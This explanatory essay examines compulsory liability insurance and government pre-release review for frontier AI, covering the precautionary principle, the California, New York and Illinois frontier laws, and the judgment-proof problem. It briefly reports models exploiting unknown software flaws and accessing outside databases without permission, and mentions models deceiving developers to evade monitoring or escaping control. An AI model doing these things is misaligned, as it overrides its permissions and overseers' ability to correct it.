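# Mandatory insurance and government review before release for high-risk AI

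## What are compulsory insurance and pre-release review, and why are they proposed for AI?

Lawmakers, researchers and some AI companies have proposed compulsory insurance and pre-release review for the most powerful AI systems. Under compulsory insurance, a developer could not release such a system without a policy that pays for harm the system does to other people. Under pre-release review, a government body or a government-approved private body examines the system before the public can use it. Review may be voluntary or binding, and it is called licensing when the law forbids release until an authority approves. Other fields already have similar requirements. Drivers in most countries must carry liability insurance, and drug makers must get approval before they sell a medicine.

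Both rules respond to the same problem, which economists call an externality. A developer that releases a new model collects the revenue and gains a lead over its rivals. If the model then helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, much of the loss falls on patients who never dealt with the developer, which is called third-party harm. Suppose a release is worth $2 billion to the developer and has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage to strangers, so the expected damage is $5 billion. The developer gains by releasing if it will pay for none of the damage, but if it must pay for all of it, it does better to wait or to spend money on safety until the chance of disaster falls below 0.4%.

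Benefits also spill over, though. If the same release would bring the public $10 billion of value that the developer can't charge for, society comes out ahead on average despite the risk. A rule that makes the developer pay for every harm but gives it no credit for the wider benefit would then stop a release worth making. Much of the disagreement about both proposals is over whether the spillover harms or the spillover benefits are larger.

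OpenAI was already openly advocating licences for powerful frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. US policy then moved towards deregulation and has since moved part of the way back. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for government to examine models before release. In October, the Trump administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, as Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). By then, some of the risks had already occurred. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission.

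### Rules before harm and rules after it

The law can deal with a dangerous activity before anyone gets hurt, through standards, reviews and licences, or afterwards, through liability. Under liability, someone who has been harmed sues, and a court decides who pays. The prospect of paying is meant to make firms careful in advance, without officials having to work out what careful means for a technology that the firms understand better than the government does. This fails if nobody can trace the harm to its source, if the firm is judgment-proof (its assets are too small to pay for the harm it caused), or if money can't repair the damage.

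A licence avoids those difficulties by requiring a decision before release. The developer applies with evidence, such as test results. The authority then grants the licence, refuses it, or grants it with conditions, and can usually withdraw it later. Releasing without a licence is an offence. The main weakness is that the authority must judge the danger before the model has been widely used, and it can as easily block a useful model as approve a harmful one. Registration is a much lighter requirement, under which a firm tells the authority who it is but the authority has no say over whether the product is safe.

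The usual liability claim is negligence. The injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a harm the law compensates. Under a well-known American test of reasonable care, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, skipping a precaution is negligent when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the loss (P) multiplied by its size (L), or B < P × L. If a $1 million safety test would have removed a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 billion loss, P × L is $5 million, so the developer should have run the test. Courts rarely apply the formula so literally, and nobody has a good figure for P for a new kind of model.

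Under strict liability, the developer must pay if the injured person proves that its system caused the harm, even if the developer was careful. American courts treat blasting with explosives this way. The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution. Strict liability moves that risk from the public, who bear it under negligence, to the developer. The developer then has a reason to consider whether to release the model at all, as well as how carefully to do it.

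A liability policy is a contract under which an insurer pays damages that the policyholder owes to others. The policyholder pays a price in advance, called the premium, and bears the first part of any loss, called the deductible. The limit is the most that the insurer will pay. Suppose a developer has a policy with a $10 million deductible and a limit of $500 million above it. If a court awards victims $300 million, the developer pays $10 million and the insurer pays $290 million. If the award is $2 billion, the insurer pays $500 million and the developer owes the remaining $1.5 billion, which it may not have. A law that makes insurance compulsory therefore has to set a minimum limit, or developers could comply by buying a policy that covers very little.

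Compulsory insurance falls between rules that apply after harm and rules that apply before it. It depends on liability, because the insurer pays only when a court would hold the developer responsible or the parties settle on that basis. But the developer pays the premium before any harm occurs, so an insurer that charges more for riskier models gives the developer a reason to reduce the risk while it still can. The insurer may also require tests or safeguards as a condition of cover. If the law forbids release without insurance and no insurer will cover a model, insurers have something close to a veto over its release, even though no official has reviewed it.

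People support AI insurance for different reasons. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the frontier developers, that would enforce safety standards because its members' own money would be at stake. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) presents a working insurance market as a way to speed up AI adoption. These aims are compatible, but an insurer strict enough to satisfy Dattani might disappoint some of the businesses Allen has in mind.

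Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so a law that narrows liability also narrows what the insurance covers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have excused a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Such a developer would not have been liable for critical harms caused by ordinary carelessness, and a compulsory policy would have had little left to cover. By contrast, US Senate negotiators were debating in September whether the commerce secretary should be able to request proof that AI developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing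 catastrophe* (2026). Developers could then be asked to show reasonable care before anyone is hurt, whereas a court in a negligence case considers it only afterwards.

### Which AI counts as high-risk

In law, "high-risk AI" can refer to how a system is used or to how capable its model is. Software that ranks job applicants or helps diagnose patients is high-risk in the first sense because it can seriously harm individuals, even if its model is small and old. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), California law already requires an inventory of the "high-risk automated decision systems" in state agencies. The EU's AI Act also applies the term mainly to uses. The second sense covers models whose capabilities make them risky, regardless of their intended use. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, makes the same distinction between state bills on frontier models and bills on applications such as companion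 chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

Proposals for compulsory insurance and binding review mostly concern frontier models, which are harder to review and insure than tools built for one purpose. A reviewer can test a hiring tool against its known purpose, and the tool's errors tend to produce many modest losses that an insurer can count. A frontier model goes into thousands of products that its developer never sees, and the losses people fear most from it haven't happened yet. The categories overlap, since a hospital's diagnostic software may run on a frontier model.

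Three US states define frontier models in law. California was first, with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025; the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly). All three cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

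These laws aim to prevent a narrow class of very large harms. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft. Ten thousand small frauds, each a separate incident, would fall outside the definition however much they cost in total.

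Computing power is a convenient but crude measure. A developer knows the figure before training begins, but a model's size doesn't determine how dangerous it is. According to CSIS, the EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations and lets the European AI Office designate smaller ones. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, so a threshold of 10^25 would have covered about six times as many models as one of 10^26. Developers rarely publish the figure, so the true counts were probably higher. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill, on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones. To address this concern, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether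 to update the definitions.

### What the state laws already demand

All three laws require a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include deaths or injuries from a loss of control and, in some circumstances, a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

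| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
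| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Government approval before release | No | No | No |
| Compulsory insurance | No | No | No |

New York and Illinois have registration requirements that, on a quick reading, come closest to a licence. In both states, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Neither law lets the state reject it because a model is unsafe, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that New York had opened registration by mid-November 2026, when the attorney general announced a unit to enforce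 the act.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's audit requirement the most significant difference between the three laws. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit can reveal that a developer broke its promises, but it does not test whether those promises were good enough, because no state has set a maximum level of risk for a model.

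Legislators have tried to go further but have mostly backed down. According to CSIS, drafts of both the New York and California laws included outside checks, but these were removed before the final versions, in New York after fierce opposition. One California draft, available on CalMatters, would have required yearly audits from 2030.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. In California, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps them at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue of a "large" developer, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. The New York and Illinois laws give injured people no new right to sue for violations, though both leave existing remedies in place. Someone harmed by a frontier model must therefore still bring an ordinary claim such as negligence, and New York's law expressly preserves the developer's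 right to argue that another person or factor was responsible. The published frameworks may help such claimants a little, because a developer that ignored its own written precautions will find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have expected it to take them.

Supporters of the state laws defend this restraint. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may lock in ineffective policies and late action may leave society open to serious harm, and presents SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence that later policies will need. Insurance and licensing would require more evidence than is available now, since an insurer has to set a price and a reviewer has to approve or reject a release. However, all three laws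 allow a developer to publish its risk assessment when it releases the model. If the assessment is alarming but the company's own framework permits the release, these laws give the state no power to stop it.

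## What does the precautionary principle say, and can it guide decisions about AI?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it will happen. West German governments adopted an early version in the 1970s while dealing with acid rain and North Sea pollution, and the idea has since spread through environmental, food and health law. The principle bears on compulsory insurance and pre-release review because both would bind developers before anyone knows how likely a frontier model is to cause a disaster. But people use the term for anything from a reminder that regulators needn't wait for certainty to a ban on anything that nobody has shown to be safe.

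### Weak and strong forms

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one argument for delay but does little else. A government can still decide that a measure costs too much, and the text doesn't specify whether industry must prove safety or the regulator must prove danger.

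In 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The resulting *Wingspread Statement* went much further. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even a minor one, and includes no test of cost. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity, rather than on the public.

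The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) falls between these. A decision-maker must first identify a possible harm and get as complete a scientific evaluation as the evidence allows. Any measure must then be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures in similar fields, open to revision, and based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. It must not aim for zero risk. The options range from a ban to funding research or warning the public. The Commission notes that the law already treats medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until businesses do the scientific work to show otherwise, but it declines to make that a general rule.

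The strictest wording came from Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, in testimony to the US Senate in 2002. If an activity risked significant damage and scientists were uncertain about that risk, he wanted governments to prevent the activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

| | Harm that triggers action | Do the costs of acting count? | Who must prove what |
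|---|---|---|---|
| *Rio Declaration* (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Yes | No rule |
| European Commission (2000) | A possible danger that science can't yet measure | Yes, with health above economic considerations | Decided case by case |
| SEHN (1998) | Any threat to health or the environment | No mention | The proponent, to an unstated standard |
| Blackwelder (2002) | Significant damage | No mention | The proponent, that no damage will occur |

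Lawyers usually call a version of the precautionary principle weak if it lets regulators act without proof of harm, and strong if it puts the burden of proof on the innovator. The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which is how much the innovator has to prove. A developer might have to show that its model will never hurt anyone, or only that the benefits probably exceed the harms. Both rules are strong by this definition, but only the first would stop every frontier model.

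### Does the strong form forbid everything?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak forms of the principle. He calls them truistic but useful, because well-organised industries often demand certainty before they accept any rule. He criticises the strong form, which he takes to require strict rules against any possible danger to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost.

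His objection is that a rule against any step that might do serious harm forbids every option, since regulation creates risks too. Strict drug testing keeps dangerous medicines away from patients, but it also keeps good medicines from patients who need them now. Similarly, suppose a regulator blocks an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws, because attackers might use it. Hospitals then go without a tool that would have found the flaws in their own systems, and the attackers may get a similar model from somewhere else.

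Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size, so harm from a new product weighs more with them than missing out on a cure. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and they picture the bad outcome without considering how likely it is. Governments that endorse precaution are selective in the same way. Around 2000, Europe was more cautious about hormones in beef and the United States was more cautious about mad cow disease, so neither was more precautionary across the board.

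Another law professor, Noah Sachs, gives the fullest reply in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He argues that Sunstein attacks a definition, close to Blackwelder's, that hardly any law has used. Under Sachs's own definition, the government regulates by default when an activity poses a serious threat, and the applicant can overturn the default by meeting a standard that the legislature has set. That standard may even be a cost-benefit test, with the applicant doing the analysis instead of the government. American law already works this way for new drugs and pesticides, and both industries still operate.

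His best evidence is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which did the opposite by leaving the US environmental regulator to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk". The regulator restricted five chemicals in 35 years. A court threw out its ban on most uses of asbestos in 1991, and by 2011 it had not used that power again against any chemical already on the market. Manufacturers had little reason to study their own products, because those products stayed legal without evidence of risk. The European Union's later chemicals law gives firms the opposite incentive by denying market access to those that supply no safety data.

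I find his defence of drug approval a little less convincing where he cites antibiotics as proof that innovation survives a strong rule. Many of the famous antibiotics date from before 1962, when a drug application still took effect unless the regulator objected.

Sachs answers the objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis, but his version leaves most of the guidance to the statute. The legislature decides which risks to guard against and how much proof to require, while the principle determines only what happens when evidence is missing. This is still useful because a law needs some default for that situation, and allowing products onto the market until the government proves harm is also a default.

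### Proportionality, catastrophe and ruin

The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to repair the principle. According to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he holds that every version has three parts: a harm, a level of knowledge about it, and a recommended precaution. Proportionality adds two constraints. Consistency bars a version from recommending a precaution that it would also forbid, and efficiency requires it to prefer the cheaper of two precautions that would both work.

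One version of the precautionary principle is "if there is a scientifically plausible way for an activity to lead to catastrophe, restrict it severely". Under this version, a national ban on frontier models fails the consistency test if the ban could plausibly give a hostile state a decisive military lead. Its supporters would then need a narrower precaution, such as secure testing before release. If that scenario is far-fetched, the ban passes. Steel's constraints therefore stop the principle from contradicting itself, but people can still disagree about which catastrophes are plausible.

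Others keep the strong form only for extreme cases. Sunstein himself later proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators attend to the worst case if it is catastrophic, the cost of prevention isn't huge, and the money has no more urgent use. Sachs objects that this principle would rarely apply, because preventing a catastrophe nearly always costs a lot.

In 2006, Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes on climate change, borrowed the maximin rule, under which one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He defends it only where the threats are realistic and decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. As a general rule, maximin would be absurd, because it would stop people from ever crossing a road. For AI, the condition about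 gains is the hardest to meet, because someone with an incurable disease, for example, may care a great deal about what a better model could discover.

Nassim Taleb and co-authors argued in 2014 that the precautionary principle should cover only ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone. They reasoned that small risks of ruin add up when people keep taking them. If each of 1,000 releases carries an independent 0.1% chance of ruin, the chance of avoiding ruin in all of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Yet every release could pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because each is judged separately. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the risk stays the same from release to release. If developers learn from early models how to make later ones safer, the total risk may stay small.

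### A release decision when nobody knows the probability

The release in the earlier example would bring the developer $2 billion and the public another $10 billion, with some chance of doing $500 billion of damage. If B is the total benefit, H the harm and p the probability of that harm, a regulator that wants the best result on average should refuse when p × H is greater than B. The break-even probability is B ÷ H, or 2.4%, so the regulator should approve at the earlier figure of 1%.

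Now suppose the experts can say only that p lies between 0.1% and 10%. The expected harm could then be anything from $0.5 billion to $50 billion. If p is 0.1%, refusing the release gives up an expected net benefit of $11.5 billion, while if p is 10%, allowing it leads to an expected net loss of $38 billion. The simple rule no longer gives an answer, because the break-even point is inside the range.

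The regulator could average over the possibilities, but the result depends on how it does so:

- If it treats 0.1%, 1% and 10% as equally likely, the average is 3.7%. The expected harm is $18.5 billion, and it should refuse.
- If it spreads its belief smoothly, giving the stretch from 0.1% to 1% the same total weight as the stretch from 1% to 10%, the average is about 2.1%. The expected harm is about $10.7 billion, and it should approve.

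Nobody has evidence that would favour one of these over the other. Both averages are well above 1%, the geometric midpoint of the range, because the high values contribute most of the expected harm. Uncertainty about p is therefore a reason for more caution than a best guess of 1% would suggest. This follows from ordinary averaging and needs no special principle. Maximin would require refusal, since the worst result of a release is a net loss of $488 billion and the worst result of a refusal is a lost benefit of $12 billion. It would require refusal even if p were one in a billion, which is why Gardiner's conditions matter.

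The regulator can also try to find out more. Suppose a perfect test could reveal which of the three equally likely values was correct. The regulator would approve at 0.1% and gain $11.5 billion, approve at 1% and gain $7 billion, and refuse at 10%. Its average gain would be about $6.2 billion, compared with nothing if it refused without testing. Real tests reveal far less, and waiting for them delays any benefits. Still, the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* links the worst of the paralysis problem to high-level yes-or-no decisions, and a regulator that can test, attach conditions or allow a limited release has more options than approving or refusing outright.

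### Counting wrongful blocks and wrongful releases

A reviewer can wrongly block a technology that would have done net good, or wrongly release one that does net harm. Precaution is mostly about preventing wrongful releases. Since 2013, a European industry group has promoted an "innovation principle" as a counterweight, under which EU institutions should fully assess the effect on innovation whenever they consider a new rule. Critics suspect its real purpose is to neutralise precaution.

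The economist Kim Kaivanto argued in 2025 that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both amount to counting the cost of both errors. He uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a signal must be before someone acts on it. A regulator sees a test result and asks how many times more likely that result would be from a harmful model than from a harmless one. It should block the model if this ratio is greater than

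[(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a wrongful block ÷ cost of a wrongful release].

In the example, a wrongful block costs $12 billion and a wrongful release costs $488 billion. If p is 1% before the test, the threshold is about 2.4, so the regulator should block only if a harmful model is at least 2.4 times as likely as a harmless one to produce the result. If p is 0.1%, the threshold rises to about 25. If p is 10%, it falls to about 0.22, and the regulator should block unless a harmless model is at least 4.5 times as likely as a harmful one to produce the result. With the same costs, a higher starting probability in effect moves the burden of proof from the government to the developer.

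The quality of the tests matters too. Suppose the best available test never gives evidence stronger than three to one in either direction. At 10%, no result could justify release, so the regulator should block at once. At 0.1%, no result could justify a block, so it should approve at once. At 1%, the result could change the decision, so it makes sense to test first. Kaivanto identifies blocking at once with weak precaution and approving at once with the weak innovation principle. Both follow from the same calculation, and in the range between them the regulator waits and monitors.

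He argues that the strong forms of the two principles do conflict, because their supporters treat some losses as too important to trade against anything else, which is mathematically like giving one of the errors infinite weight. His model may also explain why the AI debate polarises. People who don't trust any of the tests get no help from the evidence, so even a small difference in how they value the two errors leads them to opposite extremes.

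This is a good way to organise the argument, but it doesn't produce a decision about a frontier model. The regulator needs to estimate the loss from each error, and Kaivanto accepts that nobody can list these losses for a general-purpose system, because its good and bad uses are open-ended. He concludes that regulatory sandboxes, which are limited trials under official supervision, suit particular applications of such models better than the models themselves. He also expects interest groups to dispute every number in the calculation.

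### The case against applying the principle to AI

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin made an early case against applying the precautionary principle to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Their innovation principle is broader than Kaivanto's weak form. They argue that most innovations do good and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should rely on markets, courts and existing law, and add rules only where those will fail and the harm is more than minor. They particularly object to "Mother may I?" regulation, which requires a company to get permission before it uses an algorithm.

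Much of their evidence comes from past fears that proved misplaced. In 1982 a New Jersey town banned people from wearing Walkmans while crossing the street. In 2005 campaigners warned that radio chips would turn US passports into "terrorist beacons", which didn't happen. ITIF also cites research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of people who died of malnutrition in African countries that delayed approval. AEI (2024) adds the nineteenth-century laws that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every car, which held cars to walking pace and removed the main reason to own one.

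These cases show that precaution can be foolish or deadly, but not how often, because the list contains only fears that proved wrong. Even Sunstein, who opposes the strong form of the principle, points to a collection of cases, including asbestos and sulphur dioxide, in which governments reacted too slowly to real dangers.

Castro and McLaughlin of ITIF also concede that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, because a mistake could be catastrophic. Their disagreement with supporters of AI licensing is therefore largely about whether AI could in fact do harm on that scale. In 2019 they treated the idea as nonsense. AI models have since exploited unknown software flaws, which is far short of a catastrophe but makes it hard to keep calling every such worry hypothetical.

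In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer describes the choice of a default as one between a red light and a green light. He favours the green light, which he calls "permissionless innovation". People may experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and society deals with problems as they appear. This has worked well for many products that a company can recall or repair. It works badly if the first serious failure is irreversible, or if only the developers could make the case that harm will follow. The second problem arose with chemicals in the United States.

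AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) makes the more technical objection that regulators designed their risk frameworks, including the one in the EU's AI Act, for older systems that analyse large datasets. Large language models come from a different kind of computing, and the paper recommends rules for specific applications instead of general rules for the models. This fits Kaivanto's point that nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. But rules for medical or banking software won't stop someone who uses a model to attack a power grid, since the attacker isn't operating a regulated application. If the uses are unpredictable, that weakens the case for relying on either a licence or application rules.

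Industry groups often say the feared harms are made up. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, which complained that California's SB 1047 would make developers engage in "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. Defenders can reply that the precautionary principle is meant for cases of scientific uncertainty. The European Commission's version requires a scientific evaluation first, so a speculative story isn't enough to invoke it. But the Commission also asks decision-makers to consider credible minority opinion among scientists, which would cover much of the worry about AI.

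A different defence is that early rules need not be rigid. Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, present the AI Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to steer early on, when nobody knows its effects, but hard to change by the time they are clear. They think sandboxes, real-world testing and support for small firms let Europe act early and still adapt. Their position paper argues for this result more than it demonstrates it. Committing to revise rules is also easier than revising them, because officials who relax a rule may be blamed for the next accident.

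### What the principle implies for insurance and for review

Compulsory insurance needs only a weak form of the precautionary principle to justify it. The *Rio Declaration* would allow a government to require insurance against an unproven harm if the requirement were cost-effective. The developer has to show that someone will pay if its model does damage, not that the model is safe. Insurance also fits well with the "economic incentive" version of the principle that Sunstein sketches, in which governments respond to doubt by using incentives to reduce risk.

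The weak form is no longer enough if no insurer will offer a policy, because the insurance requirement then acts as a ban and needs the same justification as any other ban. Insurers could easily refuse when p is so uncertain. An insurer that covered the whole loss in the example could defend any estimate of its expected cost between $0.5 billion and $50 billion. Insurance also does little about ruin, because a payment is useless if nobody is left to receive it. People who accept the principle only for ruin therefore have more reason to support government review than mandatory insurance.

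Which form of the precautionary principle government review needs depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A voluntary examination, or a binding one that allows release unless the government shows a danger, needs only a weak form. A licensing regime needs a strong form, because the model stays off the market until the developer has met its burden of proof. Sachs's version is enough for this, without going as far as Blackwelder's, provided that the legislature specifies which harms count and how much risk it will tolerate. Otherwise, a cautious official can always ask for proof that no damage will occur, which no developer of a general-purpose model could supply.

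## What would compulsory insurance add to ordinary liability?

A firm can't lose more in a lawsuit than it owns, so the threat of being sued gives it no reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they own. An electric utility worth $100 million is in the same position when it considers building a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. It may spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk.

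### A developer that can't pay for the harm

Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm to other people. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year would halve that chance, reducing expected harm by $2.5 billion a year, from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. But the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by only $0.25 billion, from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion. Because that is less than the $1 billion cost, the developer doesn't take the precaution, even though society would benefit from it.

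Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $300 billion of liability cover, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the claims it expects to pay. Without the precaution, the premium is $3 billion a year. If the insurer can see that the developer has taken the precaution, the premium falls to $1.5 billion. The precaution costs $1 billion and saves $1.5 billion in premiums, so the developer takes it.

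The table adds up the developer's premium, its spending on the precaution and the expected loss of its own assets. A disaster would still wipe out those assets because the harm is larger than the insurance cover.

| Expected yearly cost, in $ billions | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 5.0 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Developer with no insurance | 0.5 | 1.25 | No |
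| Developer with $20 billion of cover | 0.7 | 1.35 | No |
| Developer with $300 billion of cover | 3.5 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Developer with $300 billion of cover, if the insurer can't see the precaution | 3.5 | 4.25 | No |

The $300 billion of insurance in this example is far above the roughly $20 billion that Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives as the most a single company can buy. The precaution pays for itself only when cover exceeds $150 billion, so $20 billion of cover would leave this developer's decision unchanged. The example therefore shows how compulsory insurance could work, but it doesn't show that a requirement of a realistic size would have this effect.

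The insurer must also be able to pay. An insurer with only $100 billion would expect to lose $1 billion a year rather than $3 billion, and competition could push the premium down towards that level. The precaution would then cut the premium by only $0.5 billion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that insurers also lack the money to cover the most extreme losses. He supports compulsory insurance but relies on it only for harms that private capital can cover. Solvency rules help up to a point. In Europe, as Trout notes, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive the year with 99.5% confidence, but a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance could fall outside that standard.

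The basic argument for making the insurance compulsory is that no developer in this position would choose to buy the $300 billion policy, even though victims could then collect roughly $350 billion instead of $50 billion. The developer would pay $3 billion a year, and a disaster would still bankrupt it, because the remaining $200 billion of harm is four times its assets.

The figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that took the precaution would normally not be liable, and Shavell showed that this makes the judgment-proof problem milder. In the example, a developer would take the precaution once its assets exceeded $200 billion under strict liability alone, or $100 billion under negligence. A developer with $50 billion would not take it under either rule.

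A government could instead require developers to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that insurance is the better rule if insurers can observe how careful a firm is. A firm can then operate if it can afford to pay for the expected harm, even if it couldn't pay for the actual harm. A $200 billion asset requirement would exclude almost every start-up, including safe ones, while a safe start-up might be able to pay a premium, perhaps by borrowing against future revenue. If insurers can't observe care, an asset requirement may be better, because it doesn't make firms less careful. Shavell also thinks that neither rule helps much when the people at risk are a firm's own customers and can judge the danger, since they will pay more for a safer product. This is one reason proposals for AI focus on third-party harm.

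### Moral hazard and the insurer's tools

Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because someone else will pay for the loss. Suppose another precaution costs $0.2 billion a year and also halves the chance of disaster. An uninsured developer would take it, because it reduces the expected loss of its own assets by $0.25 billion. With full cover of $500 billion from an insurer that couldn't observe the developer's precautions, the developer would save nothing by taking this one and would skip it, so compulsory insurance would have raised the risk.

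Shavell's example is a utility with $200 million of assets and a compulsory $1 billion policy. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility has less reason to train them than it had before it was insured. More generally, Shavell proved that a firm with compulsory full cover takes the right amount of care if insurers can observe it, and none if they can't. Most real insurers can observe some precautions and not others. An insurer could probably confirm that a developer keeps a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on secure computers, but would find it harder to tell whether staff take a worrying test result seriously.

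Deductibles, the standard remedy for moral hazard, work poorly for rare disasters. If the developer must pay the first $1 billion of any claim, halving a 1% annual chance of disaster saves it an average of only $5 million a year. Raising the premium after a claim works well for drivers, who have many small accidents, but comes too late if the first claim is a catastrophe.

The insurer therefore has to judge the risk in advance. Weil suggests it could base the premium on the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys the model. It could charge more where the evidence is unclear, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to examine. Policies would last a year, and a major change, such as a new training run or the public release of a model's weights, would prompt the insurer to reassess the risk.

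Insurers can also inspect a firm, give it safety advice, and make cover conditional on particular safeguards. If the firm refuses to fix a problem, they can decline to renew the policy. Some fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules, as American car insurers did for airbags.

Insurers may refuse to pay a claim if a policyholder breaks the terms of its policy. This usual sanction fits badly with the aims of a compulsory scheme because, although it punishes the firm, it also leaves the victims of a reckless developer worse off than those of a careful one. A law could avoid this by making the insurer pay victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

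A more serious problem is that liability insurers lose money when their clients have to pay damages, not whenever their clients do harm. Better legal defence may reduce those losses at a lower cost than better safety. Trout calls this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail, and he cites research on cyber insurance in which insurers brought in lawyers who kept damaging findings hidden. An AI developer could similarly avoid running a test that might later help a claimant prove carelessness. Strict liability makes this tactic less useful because claimants don't have to prove carelessness.

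### When could insurers make AI safer?

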